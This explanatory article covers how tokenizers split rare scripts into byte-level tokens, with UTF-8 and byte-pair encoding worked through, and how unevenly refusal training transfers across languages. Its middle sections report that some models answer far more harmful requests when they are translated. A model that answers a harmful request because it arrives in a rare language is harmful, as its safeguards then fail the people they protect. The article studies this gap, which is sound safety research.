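# How splitting rare scripts into many tokens affects the safety behaviour of language models

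## How does text reach a language model, and how is the model trained to refuse?

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing, at each step, a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are units from a fixed list (the vocabulary) and may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or single bytes. A separate program, the tokenizer, turns text into tokens. Developers fix the tokenizer before they train the model, and build it from a sample of text in which English usually dominates. It splits words in scripts that are rare in that sample into many short tokens, while a common English word takes one. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and some models refuse less reliably in languages that were scarce in training. Heavy splitting and weak refusal therefore tend to occur in the same languages, and it is not obvious whether one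 causes the other.

### From characters to vectors

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, a standard that covers nearly all writing systems in use, assigns each character a number called its code point. In the sentence "Peace is near.", the capital P is 80, the small e is 101, and the space is 32. The sentence has 14 code points, one for each character, including the spaces and the full stop.

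The code points then become bytes, the eight-bit units in which computers store data. The usual encoding, UTF-8, uses one to four bytes per character. Unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation take one byte each, so the sentence takes 14 bytes. *Character encodings*, an introduction from the web standards body W3C, gives examples of longer encodings: the Hebrew letter alef takes two bytes, a common Chinese character three and a rare one four. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, specifies three bytes for all characters with code points from 2,048 to 65,535, a range that includes Hindi, Thai and Amharic letters. The Amharic word for peace, ሰላም (*selam*), has three characters and takes nine bytes, while the English word takes five.

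Needing nine bytes instead of five is a small disadvantage. Larger differences arise in the next step, when the tokenizer groups the bytes into tokens. A tokenizer built mainly from English text would typically split the example sentence into four tokens: "Peace", " is", " near" and the full stop, with each space attached to the word after it. It then replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary.

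These numbers are arbitrary labels. The model looks up an embedding for each one, which is a vector of hundreds to thousands of numbers (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Training adjusts the embeddings so that tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The vectors then pass through the model's layers, and each layer updates every token's vector based on the tokens around it. For example, "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about a river as in one about a deposit, but its vectors after the last layer are quite different. The model uses the intermediate vectors, called activations, for whatever it computes about a request, including whether the request is harmful.

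A language model receives tokens rather than letters, which is why, until recently, models miscounted the r's in "strawberry". A model can still learn how its tokens are spelled indirectly, but only with enough data, and *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) argues that having to do so makes learning less efficient. Rare scripts lack that data.

### How byte-pair encoding fills the vocabulary

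Most tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, a compression method from 1994. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for text. The method starts from the smallest symbols, counts all adjacent pairs, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose.

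Their toy corpus has four words: "newest" six times, "low" five times, "widest" three times and "lower" twice. At the start, every word is a string of single letters. The most common pairs are e+s and s+t, which each occur nine times, in "newest" and "widest". The program breaks the tie by taking the pair it found first, so "es" becomes a token. Without the end-of-word marker that Sennrich and colleagues also use, the first seven merges are as follows.

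| Merge | Pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 5 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 6 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 7 | new + est | 6 | newest |

Suppose the vocabulary is now full. The two most frequent words, "newest" and "low", have become single tokens. "Lower" takes three (low, e, r) and "widest" takes four (w, i, d, est). To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so "lowest", which is not in the corpus, becomes "low" and "est". Both are sensible pieces that will have appeared in other words in the model's training text.

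Most current tokenizers start from the 256 possible byte values instead of from characters, as *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes. This changes nothing for the English words, because each of their letters is a single byte. It also means the tokenizer can represent any character that has no token of its own as separate byte tokens (byte fallback). If the Amharic word ሰላም is added to the corpus once, no pair of bytes in it occurs more than three times. The last merge in the table needed six occurrences, so the word is still nine tokens long when the vocabulary is full. An Amharic word that isn't in the corpus would also be split into single bytes.

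Real vocabularies typically hold 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, by Barolo's figures, and are built the same way. Each merge goes to the most frequent pair in the whole corpus, whatever language it comes from. This gives Latin letters two advantages. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, point out that training text leans heavily towards well-resourced languages in the Latin script, and that more than 500 languages use the script. Unicode encodes letters by script, not language (French, German and English share one code point for Y), so a pair of Latin letters is counted across every language that uses it, while a pair of Ethiopic letters is counted only across Amharic and a few neighbouring languages.

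Scarcity in the tokenizer's sample is only part of the cause. Ahia and colleagues trained tokenizers on the same content in different languages, one per script, with vocabularies of 5,000 to 50,000 tokens. Even with the largest vocabularies, some scripts still needed more tokens per sentence than others. They attributed the remaining differences to properties of the languages and their scripts.

### A rare script is not the same as a low-resource language

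A rare script is a writing system with little text in the data that developers use to train tokenizers and models. A low-resource language is one with little text in any script. The two categories overlap and are easy to confuse.

Yoruba and Amharic, both low-resource languages, show the difference. Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet with some added marks, so it can reuse tokens that entered the vocabulary from English and French text. These tokens may split Yoruba words in places that make no sense in the language, and a dotted letter such as ọ takes three bytes, but most Yoruba letters are single bytes that occur in many longer tokens. Amharic uses the Ethiopic script, so its words cannot reuse any of the tokens from English.

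The mismatch runs the other way too. When Mehta and colleagues ran the tokenizer of Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, on parallel text in 111 languages, script predicted the amount of splitting better than resource level did. Hindi, which they class as high-resource, needed over four times as many tokens as English, far more than many Latin-script languages with less text. (Resource level is itself a loose measure. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, start from the same published taxonomy and place Hindi in their low-resource tier.)

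### How a model learns to refuse

A model's first and longest training phase, pretraining, teaches it to predict the next token in a very large body of mostly web text. The resulting model continues any text it receives, including a harmful request. It learns to refuse in a later phase, post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard method, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model trained on these demonstrations. Contractors then ranked alternative answers to further prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The same method teaches refusal when the demonstrations include refusals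 and the rankings place a refusal above a harmful answer. A newer method, direct preference optimization, omits the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely.

Training adjusts the model's weights until the activations produced by harmful examples lead to the wording of a refusal, without anyone writing an explicit rule to refuse harmful requests. Refusal generalizes to another language if the model also refuses harmful requests in that language when its refusal training included few or none of them. This can happen only if a translated request produces activations similar enough to those produced by the training examples.

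How much this matters depends on which languages the training examples are in. The InstructGPT prompts were mostly English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were English only. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) looked at 24 leading models with a published system report and counted 20 with wide multilingual support, but only five whose developers reported safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. The true number may be higher, since developers may do more than they report.

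Refusal carries over from English to other languages, but unevenly. Krasnodębska and colleagues began with versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 from which others had removed the refusal direction, the direction in the activations that controls whether the model refuses. They trained the models to refuse again using 2,889 English preference pairs. They then measured the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, in 12 European languages. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the rate fell below 0.1% in English and to 0.2% in Spanish, but only from 73% to 20% in Slovenian and from 72% to 14% in Slovak. Training on all 12 languages brought the Slovenian and Slovak rates below 2%, although that run used twelve times as many pairs, which may explain part of the improvement. With English pairs alone, however, the 8-billion-parameter model's compliance rate stayed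 below 7% in every language.

Current open models are just as uneven across languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested models on 200 harmful English requests and translated variants of them across a set of 60 languages. Olmo 3.1 32B complied with none of the English requests but 13.7% of the translated variants. Qwen3.5 27B complied with at most 0.5% of either. Llama 3.3 70B complied more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). A gap between English and other languages is therefore common but not inevitable, and an average over 60 languages can hide bad results in a few.

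### Two explanations for the gap

One explanation for missed refusals in rare scripts is the way the tokenizer splits words. In English, a word that marks a request as dangerous is usually one or two tokens, and the same tokens recur across the refusal examples. In a heavily split script, the same word becomes a series of short tokens, perhaps single bytes, each of which also occurs in many harmless words. The model has to assemble the word's meaning from these tokens across its layers. If it does so incompletely, the request may not produce the internal pattern that refusal training relies on, and the model may answer. Shah and colleagues propose a version of this hypothesis, in which the model will struggle to apply the refusals it has learned where safety concepts are "loosely bound across fragmented tokens". They expect the effect to grow with fertility, the average number of tokens per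 word.

The rival explanation is that the model handles the language badly, refusals included, because the language was rare in training, regardless of how its script is tokenized. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) proposes two untested mechanisms for this. A model could fail to recognise a harmful request because pretraining included too little text in the language, or it could recognise the harm but not tend to refuse because safety training included too few examples.

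The two explanations are hard to tell apart because a scarcity of text contributes to both. A script with little text on the web gets few merges when developers build the tokenizer, and they then have little text in its languages to train the model on. Shah and colleagues describe Khmer, Lao and Burmese, among others, as virtually absent from instruction training, and each of these three languages has its own script. We would expect a correlation between token counts and unsafe answers under either explanation. Shah and colleagues call fertility a structural driver of the failures in one place and training data coverage "the operative variable" in another. They also measured sycophancy, which is related to refusal but is a different behaviour. They tested whether a model gives a higher probability to a fixed reply that agrees with the user than to one that disagrees or declines.

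The two accounts make different predictions for languages that have plenty of text but a heavily split script, or little text but the Latin alphabet. If splitting makes models less safe, they should be less safe in Hindi than the amount of Hindi text would suggest, and safer in Yoruba than in Amharic even where the two languages have equally little text. Two models trained on identical data with different tokenizers should also refuse at different rates. If scarcity of text is the cause, models should fail about as often in Yoruba as in Amharic, and a new tokenizer should change little. The Slovenian result already rules out the strongest form of the tokenizer account, since refusal transferred poorly to Slovenian even though it uses the Latin alphabet. Heavy splitting may still make models less safe in scripts where a single word can take nine tokens.

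## What happens to a character that has no token of its own?

Most current tokenizers represent such a character as UTF-8 bytes, so the Amharic word ሰላም can take nine tokens. The number depends on how many bytes each letter has and which bytes the tokenizer can join.

### How UTF-8 encodes a letter

UTF-8 splits the binary form of a code point into groups of bits and puts each group in a byte after a fixed prefix. The prefix of the first byte, called the lead byte, shows how many bytes the character takes. Every later byte is called a continuation byte and starts with 10. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) sets out the layout below, in which each x is one bit of the code point. Programmers write code points in hexadecimal (base 16) after U+. Each hexadecimal digit stands for four bits, so a byte takes two digits.

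| Code points | Bytes | Layout |
|---|---|---|
| U+0000 to U+007F | 1 | 0xxxxxxx |
| U+0080 to U+07FF | 2 | 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx |
| U+0800 to U+FFFF | 3 | 1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx |
| U+10000 to U+10FFFF | 4 | 11110xxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx |

The first letter of the Khmer alphabet, ក (*ka*), is U+1780, or 0001 0111 1000 0000 in binary. The three-byte layout holds exactly 16 bits, four in the lead byte and six in each continuation byte, so the groups are 0001, 011110 and 000000. Adding their prefixes gives 11100001, 10011110 and 10000000, or E1 9E 80 in hexadecimal.

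Adlam, an alphabet for the West African language Fula, has higher code points. Its first letter is U+1E900, which needs 17 bits, one more than the three-byte layout can hold. The four-byte layout holds 21, so the encoder pads the number with leading zeros and splits it into 000, 011110, 100100 and 000000. The resulting bytes are F0 9E A4 80.

The number of bytes in a letter depends on its script's place in Unicode, not on how complex the letter is. N'Ko, a script for the Manding languages of West Africa, occupies the last 64 code points that fit into two bytes. Tifinagh, which Berber languages use, and Ol Chiki, the script of Santali in India, need three bytes per letter.

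| Script | Example | Code point | Bytes | How the script's letters begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N'Ko | ߊ | U+07CA | DF 8A | DF |
| Tifinagh | ⴰ | U+2D30 | E2 B4 B0 | E2 B4 or E2 B5 |
| Ol Chiki | ᱚ | U+1C5A | E1 B1 9A | E1 B1 |
| Khmer | ក | U+1780 | E1 9E 80 | E1 9E or E1 9F |
| Adlam | 𞤀 | U+1E900 | F0 9E A4 80 | F0 9E A4 or F0 9E A5 |

Letters of one script start with the same bytes because Unicode gives them neighbouring code points, which differ mainly in their last bits, and UTF-8 puts those bits in the last byte. The main Khmer block has 128 code points, so seven bits are enough to tell them apart. The first byte is always E1 and supplies none of the seven, the second is 9E or 9F and supplies one, and the third supplies the other six. When a model reads Khmer byte by byte, the first two tokens therefore carry almost no information about which letter it is reading. The third token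 is ambiguous on its own. For example, the byte 80 ends a Khmer letter, but it also ends the Adlam letter above, the N'Ko digit zero and more than 300 Chinese characters.

### What older tokenizers did instead

Older tokenizers replaced anything outside the vocabulary with a special unknown token. *Training and Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3* (2023) describes the usual default, in which the vocabulary includes every character in the tokenizer's training sample and a word that contains any other character becomes the unknown token. If the sample had no Amharic, an Amharic sentence would turn into a row of identical tokens. The model could not distinguish a greeting from a dangerous request, and it could not reply in Amharic.

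Byte fallback keeps different characters distinct and the original text recoverable. It adds only 256 entries to the vocabulary, one for each byte. *Training Multilingual Pre-trained Language Model with Byte-level Subwords* (2021) used 512, two versions of each byte, so it needed no unknown token.

The measured benefit of byte tokens is small when the vocabulary already covers the text well. For *SMILE* (2023), a benchmark of social media text, researchers replaced the 256 rarest tokens of a web-text vocabulary with byte tokens and retrained the model. Its score rose by 0.87 points, perhaps because it could read emoji and unusual typos. A model trained on social media data, whose vocabulary suited the benchmark better, gained nothing from the same change. The benefit should be much larger for a script missing entirely from the vocabulary.

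Some tokenizers, however, lack part of the full set of bytes. Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, notes that the widely used Hugging Face Tokenizers library leaves byte fallback off by default. Three tokenizers that Meister trained only on English text lacked 32 of the 256 byte values and silently deleted those bytes when encoding text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found a tokenizer that lacked the byte F1 and replaced it with its end-of-text marker. That gap hardly matters in practice, because F1 begins only code points that Unicode has not yet assigned, but a tokenizer without E1 would damage every Khmer letter, since they all begin with that byte.

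### Two ways of using bytes

Byte-level tokenizers, which OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and its successors use, merge bytes regardless of where characters begin and end. A token can therefore contain part of a character, or the end of one and the start of the next.

Byte-fallback tokenizers start from whole characters. Every token must be valid text, except for one reserve token per byte value, which the tokenizer uses only for characters outside its vocabulary. Most of these tokenizers are built with Google's SentencePiece library. The name is a little confusing, since byte-level tokenizers also fall back on single bytes when no multi-byte token fits.

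Firestone and colleagues classify the tokenizers of Qwen, OLMo and OpenAI's models since GPT-2 as byte-level, and those of Mistral's early models and Google's Gemma 1 to 3 as byte-fallback. Meta switched Llama from byte-fallback to byte-level tokenization with its third generation. Firestone and colleagues knew of no experiment directly comparing the two designs.

The table shows how three tokenizers split the first word of the *Rigveda*, अग्निमीळे (*agnimīḷe*, "I praise Agni"), which has nine characters and 27 bytes. One is a byte-level tokenizer with a vocabulary that OpenAI used for GPT-4. The other two are hypothetical byte-fallback tokenizers that have not merged any Devanagari letters. Of these two, one has a token for every letter in the word except ळ, which is rare in Hindi, and the other has no Devanagari tokens. Slashes separate the tokens.

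| Part of the word | Byte-level (GPT-4) | Byte fallback, no token for ळ | Byte fallback, no Devanagari tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| अ (*a*) | E0 A4 / 85 | E0 A4 85 | 3 single bytes |
| ग (*g*) | E0 A4 / 97 | E0 A4 97 | 3 single bytes |
| vowel-cancelling sign and न (*n*) | E0 A5 8D E0 A4 / A8 | E0 A5 8D / E0 A4 A8 | 6 single bytes |
| sign for *i* and म (*m*) | E0 A4 BF E0 A4 / AE | E0 A4 BF / E0 A4 AE | 6 single bytes |
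| sign for *ī* | E0 A5 80 | E0 A5 80 | 3 single bytes |
| ळ (*ḷ*) | E0 A4 / B3 | E0 / A4 / B3 | 3 single bytes |
| sign for *e* | E0 A5 87 | E0 A5 87 | 3 single bytes |
| Total tokens | 12 | 11 | 27 |

In the byte-level split, E0 A4 is a token because so many Devanagari letters start with those two bytes. The fifth token, E0 A5 8D E0 A4, contains a complete vowel-cancelling sign and the first two bytes of the letter *n*. A byte-fallback tokenizer cannot form either token, because it either keeps a character whole or splits it into one token per byte. For example, Gemma 3 splits the rare Cyrillic letter ꙮ into EA, 99 and AE and leaves the rest of the word in ordinary tokens.

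Byte fallback spells out any character outside the vocabulary as byte tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) explains that merges do not apply to these tokens and that a character spelled with them acts as a chunk boundary. A Khmer letter outside the vocabulary therefore takes three tokens, however common it is in the text. A byte-level tokenizer can merge the letter's first two bytes, E1 and 9E, and reduce the count to two.

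In a byte-fallback tokenizer, a setting called character coverage determines which characters get their own tokens. The GPT-SW3 developers set it to 0.9999, so the rarest characters, which make up at most one in every 10,000 character occurrences in the tokenizer's training sample, are spelled as bytes. In a sample of a billion characters, that is up to 100,000 occurrences, so a script with only 50,000 characters in the sample could end up with no tokens for any of its letters.

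Current byte-level tokenizers differ greatly in how often they resort to single bytes. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, ran the tokenizers of three Chinese open-weight models on web text in 33 languages. They counted tokens that consist of one byte from a multi-byte character. In English these make up about 0.02% of tokens in Qwen3.8. The percentages are far higher in five languages that each have a script of their own:

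| Language | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 6.4 | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| Armenian | 9.8 | 81.5 | 90.7 |
| Khmer | 12.2 | 50.3 | 96.0 |
| Lao | 16.5 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Amharic | 45.1 | 88.3 | 88.7 |

The Khmer row shows both kinds of splitting. MiniCPM5 averages 1.05 bytes per token in Khmer, so it splits nearly every letter into three single-byte tokens. MiniMax averages 1.51, and half its tokens are single bytes, as we would expect if its vocabulary held the shared opening bytes as one token and left the last byte separate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that all three models in effect read these five scripts as bytes. That is too strong for Qwen3.8, whose Khmer tokens average 2.96 bytes, or about one letter.

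### Output that is not valid text

A model also writes with these tokens, and it can produce a byte sequence that is not valid text. Firestone and colleagues proved that this is possible for any vocabulary that contains a token that is not valid UTF-8. Text is well formed if it divides completely into the byte sequences of characters. A model can generate any sequence of tokens from its vocabulary, including a single token, so it can output the continuation byte 9E alone, which is ill-formed. The proof covers both designs because both have such tokens, but it does not show how often ill-formed output occurs.

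Software that receives ill-formed bytes can stop with an error, drop the bytes, or replace them with the replacement character U+FFFD, which usually appears as a question mark in a black diamond. Deployed tokenizers generally replace them. The Unicode standard warns against dropping bytes silently, because the text on either side then joins up and may take on a new meaning.

Valid output can also appear garbled, because chat services usually display an answer as the model generates it and may decode a character before all its bytes arrive. A program that decodes the bytes E1 9E 80 together prints ក, but if it decodes E1 9E first and then 80, it prints two replacement characters. Firestone and colleagues traced bugs of this kind in four widely used programs for running language models. The usual fix is to hold text back until the last character is complete. A related fault affected SynCode,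 a tool that forces a model's output to follow a grammar. It crashed on all 100 emoji tasks in a test when it checked whole characters, and on none after its developers switched to checking bytes.

In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters complete Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters from their first bytes. The share of fully valid outputs ranged from 0.9% for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 89.8% for Qwen3.5 9B, and seven of the ten models scored between 28% and 50%. This measure is strict because it also counts outputs that stop in the middle of a character as invalid. On a score that gives credit for unfinished characters, every model except the smallest Gemma 3 reached at least 93%.

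Writing the right character was much harder than writing a valid one. When a sentence made the intended character clear, Llama 2 completed that character 33.1% of the time, Mistral 7B 23.3%, Qwen3.5 9B 0.5% and Gemma 3 4B never. Moon and colleagues suggest that models with small vocabularies get more training in spelling characters with bytes. They also group Gemma 3 with the GPT-2-style tokenizers, whereas Firestone and colleagues class it as byte-fallback. If Firestone and colleagues are right, vocabulary size explains the results better than tokenizer design does. The test may also be unfair to models with large vocabularies, because Moon and colleagues chose characters missing from their own 8,000-token vocabulary, and larger vocabularies probably have whole tokens for many of them.

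Moon and colleagues also trained a small model and examined 51 errors in which it gave the correct bytes a higher probability than the ones it wrote. In every case, it followed the lead byte with its usual continuation byte, regardless of the intended character. After F0 it wrote 9F, the second byte of most emoji, but every Adlam letter needs 9E in that position. Developers can guarantee valid text by blocking invalid continuations during generation, but this would not correct the error because 9F is also a valid continuation.

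### Reading through bytes and partial characters

How well a model reads such text matters most for safety. Single-byte tokens are not rare in training. At the rates Zhang and colleagues estimate for Qwen3.8, a typical byte from a multi-byte character occurs as its own token about 19 million times per trillion tokens. They also checked the embeddings of four models and found that, in all four, the only bytes that looked untrained were the 13 that can never occur in valid UTF-8.

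Most of that training comes from other scripts, because the same 128 embeddings serve rare Chinese characters, emoji, leftover symbols from old fonts and every script that the vocabulary does not cover. Zhang and colleagues suspect that such an embedding represents something like the second byte of an uncommon Chinese character, but they did not test this directly. A model can still identify a letter from the bytes around it, but a Khmer letter in MiniCPM5 starts from three embeddings shaped largely by text in other scripts.

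An earlier experiment, reported in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024), tested tokens that hold part of a character. The researchers looked for pairs in which the first token ends partway through a character and the second supplies the missing bytes. They chose pairs that mix scripts, so that the model had probably never seen them together. One example is サーミ能, Japanese katakana followed by a Chinese character, where the token boundary falls inside ミ. They asked five models to repeat each phrase, using four different prompts, and counted a failure only if all four attempts went wrong. For comparison, they tested pairs of complete tokens with similar amounts of training. They also reran the original phrases with every character kept whole.

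| Model | Partial-character tokens in vocabulary | Failures, split character | Failures, complete-token pairs | Failures, same phrases kept whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,224 | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 1,222 | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1,320 | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1,307 | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 2,956 | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The last column is the best evidence that the split itself caused the failures. The phrases are identical, and the models had never seen them tokenized that way, yet four of the five models did much better. Command R did slightly worse, and Jang and colleagues could not establish why. Lack of training is unlikely to explain the failures, because they used only tokens from the better-trained half of each vocabulary.

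The failure rates do not apply to ordinary text, because nobody writes phrases like these and the experiment used at most 100 per model. In normal Hindi or Khmer, a partial-character token constantly appears next to the same few tokens, so the model can learn the combinations. Jang and colleagues published the work at a conference in November 2025, but the models date from 2024. Firestone and colleagues discuss the result but did not repeat the experiment.

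Meister offers broader evidence from ordinary text, though her study is not a replication. She trained models of 1.27 billion parameters that were identical apart from their tokenizers, and compared 29 of them on the 31 languages in their training data. Within a language, models whose tokenizers split more characters predicted text slightly worse. An increase of one standard deviation in split characters was associated with an extra 0.014 bits per byte, compared with typical scores of around 1.2. The association was smaller, at 0.004, for tokens that straddle a character boundary. The tokenizers also differed in other ways, so the split characters may not be the cause. The languages did not include Khmer or Amharic.

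In languages mostly absent from training, the relationship between splitting and prediction was reversed, and tokenizers that used more tokens per word were associated with better predictions. Meister's explanation is that a model spreads its probability over many continuations when it encounters unfamiliar bytes, whereas longer tokens learned from other languages lead it to make confident mistakes.

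## How unequally are writing systems split into tokens?

The answer depends on what we count. Researchers use several measures, and these can rank the same languages in different orders.

### Five measures on one sentence

*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) shows how GPT-4's tokenizer splits a short greeting and its translations. Slashes separate the tokens.

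- English: Have / a / great / day / !
- Portuguese: Ten / ha / um / ó / t / imo / dia / !
- Italian: Vi / aug / uro / una / bu / ona / giorn / ata / !

The table applies five measures to these sentences. Characters include spaces and the exclamation mark.

| Measure | Formula | English | Portuguese | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility | tokens ÷ words | 5/4 = 1.25 | 8/4 = 2.00 | 9/5 = 1.80 |
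| Tokens per character | tokens ÷ characters | 5/17 = 0.29 | 8/19 = 0.42 | 9/29 = 0.31 |
| Token premium | tokens ÷ tokens in the English version | 1 | 8/5 = 1.60 | 9/5 = 1.80 |
| Single-token retention rate | words that are one token ÷ words | 4/4 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% | 2/5 = 40% |
| Character split rate | multi-byte characters split across tokens ÷ all multi-byte characters | none to count | 0/1 = 0% | none to count |

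In *Beyond Fertility*, Nayeem, Alqahtani and colleagues (2025) proposed the retention rate and computed it on a list of 1,000 common words, not on running text. The character split rate, one of Meister's measures, leaves out one-byte characters because no tokenizer can split them. The only multi-byte character here is the Portuguese ó.

A rare script gives far more extreme values. Shan, a language of Myanmar, is written in a form of the Burmese script. One of its words for "you" has four characters (a consonant and three attached signs), which GPT-4's tokenizer splits into nine tokens, while the English word is a single token. The fertility and the premium are therefore both 9, and there are 2.25 tokens per character. The retention rate is zero, and the character split rate is 100%.

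### What each measure hides

Portuguese has a higher fertility (tokens per word) than Italian, but Italian has the higher token premium because it uses five words for the greeting and Portuguese uses four. Fertility doesn't account for how many words a language needs.

Measuring fertility also requires a program to identify individual words. Thai, Lao, Khmer, Burmese, Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces may count a whole clause as one word. A Thai clause of 30 tokens would then have a fertility of 30. Researchers can run a word-segmentation program first, but the result depends on where that program puts the boundaries. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) also reports tokens per 100 characters, which can be calculated for all its languages, including seven that do not put spaces between words.

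*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) divides tokens per word in each language by tokens per word in English and calls the result a premium. The premium for Amharic is 7.36 on the tokenizer used by GPT-4o and GPT-5. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) compares the tokens in each sentence directly and reports 5.91 for the same tokenizer, using sentences from the same collection. The figures probably differ because an Amharic word often expresses what takes several words in English, so the Amharic translation has fewer words. Somide's cost model assumes that both versions have the same number of words, which would make its Amharic costs roughly a quarter too high.

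Counting tokens per character avoids the problem of word boundaries, but characters carry more meaning in some scripts than in others. Petrov and colleagues found that a Chinese translation has about a third as many characters as the English original. A tokenizer could therefore use three times as many tokens per character on Chinese as on English and still need about the same number of tokens for the same content.

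The token premium compares texts with the same content, which makes it the best single measure of how many extra tokens a language needs. However, it divides by the tokenizer's own English count, so a tokenizer that splits English into many tokens looks better than it is. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) used Anthropic's token-counting service to measure the tokenizer shared by Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1. That tokenizer's French premium is 1.45, lower than DeepSeek's 1.55, yet it used about 122,000 tokens for the French text, while DeepSeek's used a little over 80,000. The premium also depends on the choice of text. Petrov and colleagues warn that their test sentences contain many English names and institutions, which may favour English.

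The retention rate shows whether common words have tokens of their own, but not how many tokens the other words are split into. A word split into two tokens and a word split into 27 both count as failures. The retention rate can also rank tokenizers differently from fertility. Of the six tokenizers that Nayeem and colleagues compared, Qwen2.5's used the most tokens per Chinese word (2.40), but it also had one of the two highest retention rates for Chinese.

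The character split rate measures how often a tokenizer breaks a single character into several tokens, a problem specific to rare scripts. It does not count splits between characters. A tokenizer that gives every Khmer letter its own token therefore scores 0%, even though every word still takes many tokens.

### How much of the gap exists before the tokenizer acts?

Part of the premium comes from the length of the translation and part from UTF-8, which uses more bytes per character for some scripts than for others. Petrov and colleagues also counted characters and bytes, so we can divide the premium into three factors:

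token premium = ratio of characters × ratio of bytes per character × ratio of tokens per byte

The table applies this to their figures for GPT-4's tokenizer. Each value is relative to English.

| Language (script) | Characters | Bytes per character | Tokens per byte | Token premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian (Latin) | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.64 |
| Simplified Chinese | 0.34 | 2.74 | 2.05 | 1.91 |
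| Bulgarian (Cyrillic) | 1.04 | 1.82 | 1.40 | 2.64 |
| Dzongkha (Tibetan) | 1.25 | 2.91 | 3.39 | 12.33 |
| Shan (Burmese) | 1.42 | 2.77 | 3.82 | 15.05 |

The first two factors give the premium of a model that reads raw bytes. For Shan this premium is 3.94, so the gap is large before any merges, and the tokenizer then widens it almost fourfold. Three-byte characters alone do not cause a high premium. Chinese characters take about as many bytes as Shan ones, but a text needs far fewer of them, and the tokenizer has more merges for them.

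The factors offer a way to account for the premium but do not establish causes. A Chinese character holds more meaning than a letter, so we shouldn't expect a Chinese token to cover as many characters as an English one.

### The first systematic measurements

Petrov and colleagues ran 17 tokenizers on FLORES-200, about 2,000 sentences professionally translated into 200 languages. Shan needed 15 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokenizer and nearly 19 times as many with GPT-2's. Tokenizers for multilingual models did better on average, but BLOOM's, from a model trained on 46 languages, still needed 12 times as many tokens for Shan as for English. Even tokenizers built for French, German or Vietnamese needed fewer tokens for English than for any other foreign language, including close relatives such as Catalan for French. Petrov and colleagues suspect this is because documents in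 other languages contain a lot of English.

In May 2023, Ahia and colleagues grouped languages by script and found that languages with their own script, such as Telugu and Georgian, needed up to five times as many tokens on ChatGPT's tokenizer as languages in the Latin script. They also tested how this affected the use of the models in 22 languages (results below).

### Current tokenizers

Two audits from autumn 2026 cover the tokenizers of widely used models. Serval counted tokens in 124 translations of English news. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) used the FLORES-200 sentences in 25 combinations of Indian language and script. Both compute the premium from total tokens, and their Hindi figures agree to within 0.1 on all three tokenizers in the table. The Chinese, French, Arabic and Khmer rows come from Serval, and the rest from Arimbur and colleagues.

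| Script | Language | OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-5) | DeepSeek (V3, V4) | Mistral (Tekken) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Simplified Chinese | 1.26 | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| Latin | French | 1.36 | 1.55 | 1.31 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 1.43 | 1.70 | 1.30 |
| Devanagari | Hindi | 1.57 | 2.81 | 1.79 |
| Bengali | Bengali | 1.72 | 2.03 | 1.95 |
| Telugu | Telugu | 1.94 | 3.77 | 2.27 |
| Tamil | Tamil | 1.98 | 3.07 | 2.18 |
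| Gurmukhi | Punjabi | 2.62 | 4.48 | 2.94 |
| Khmer | Khmer | 3.24 | 6.46 | 14.32 |
| Odia | Odia | 5.01 | 5.58 | 12.93 |
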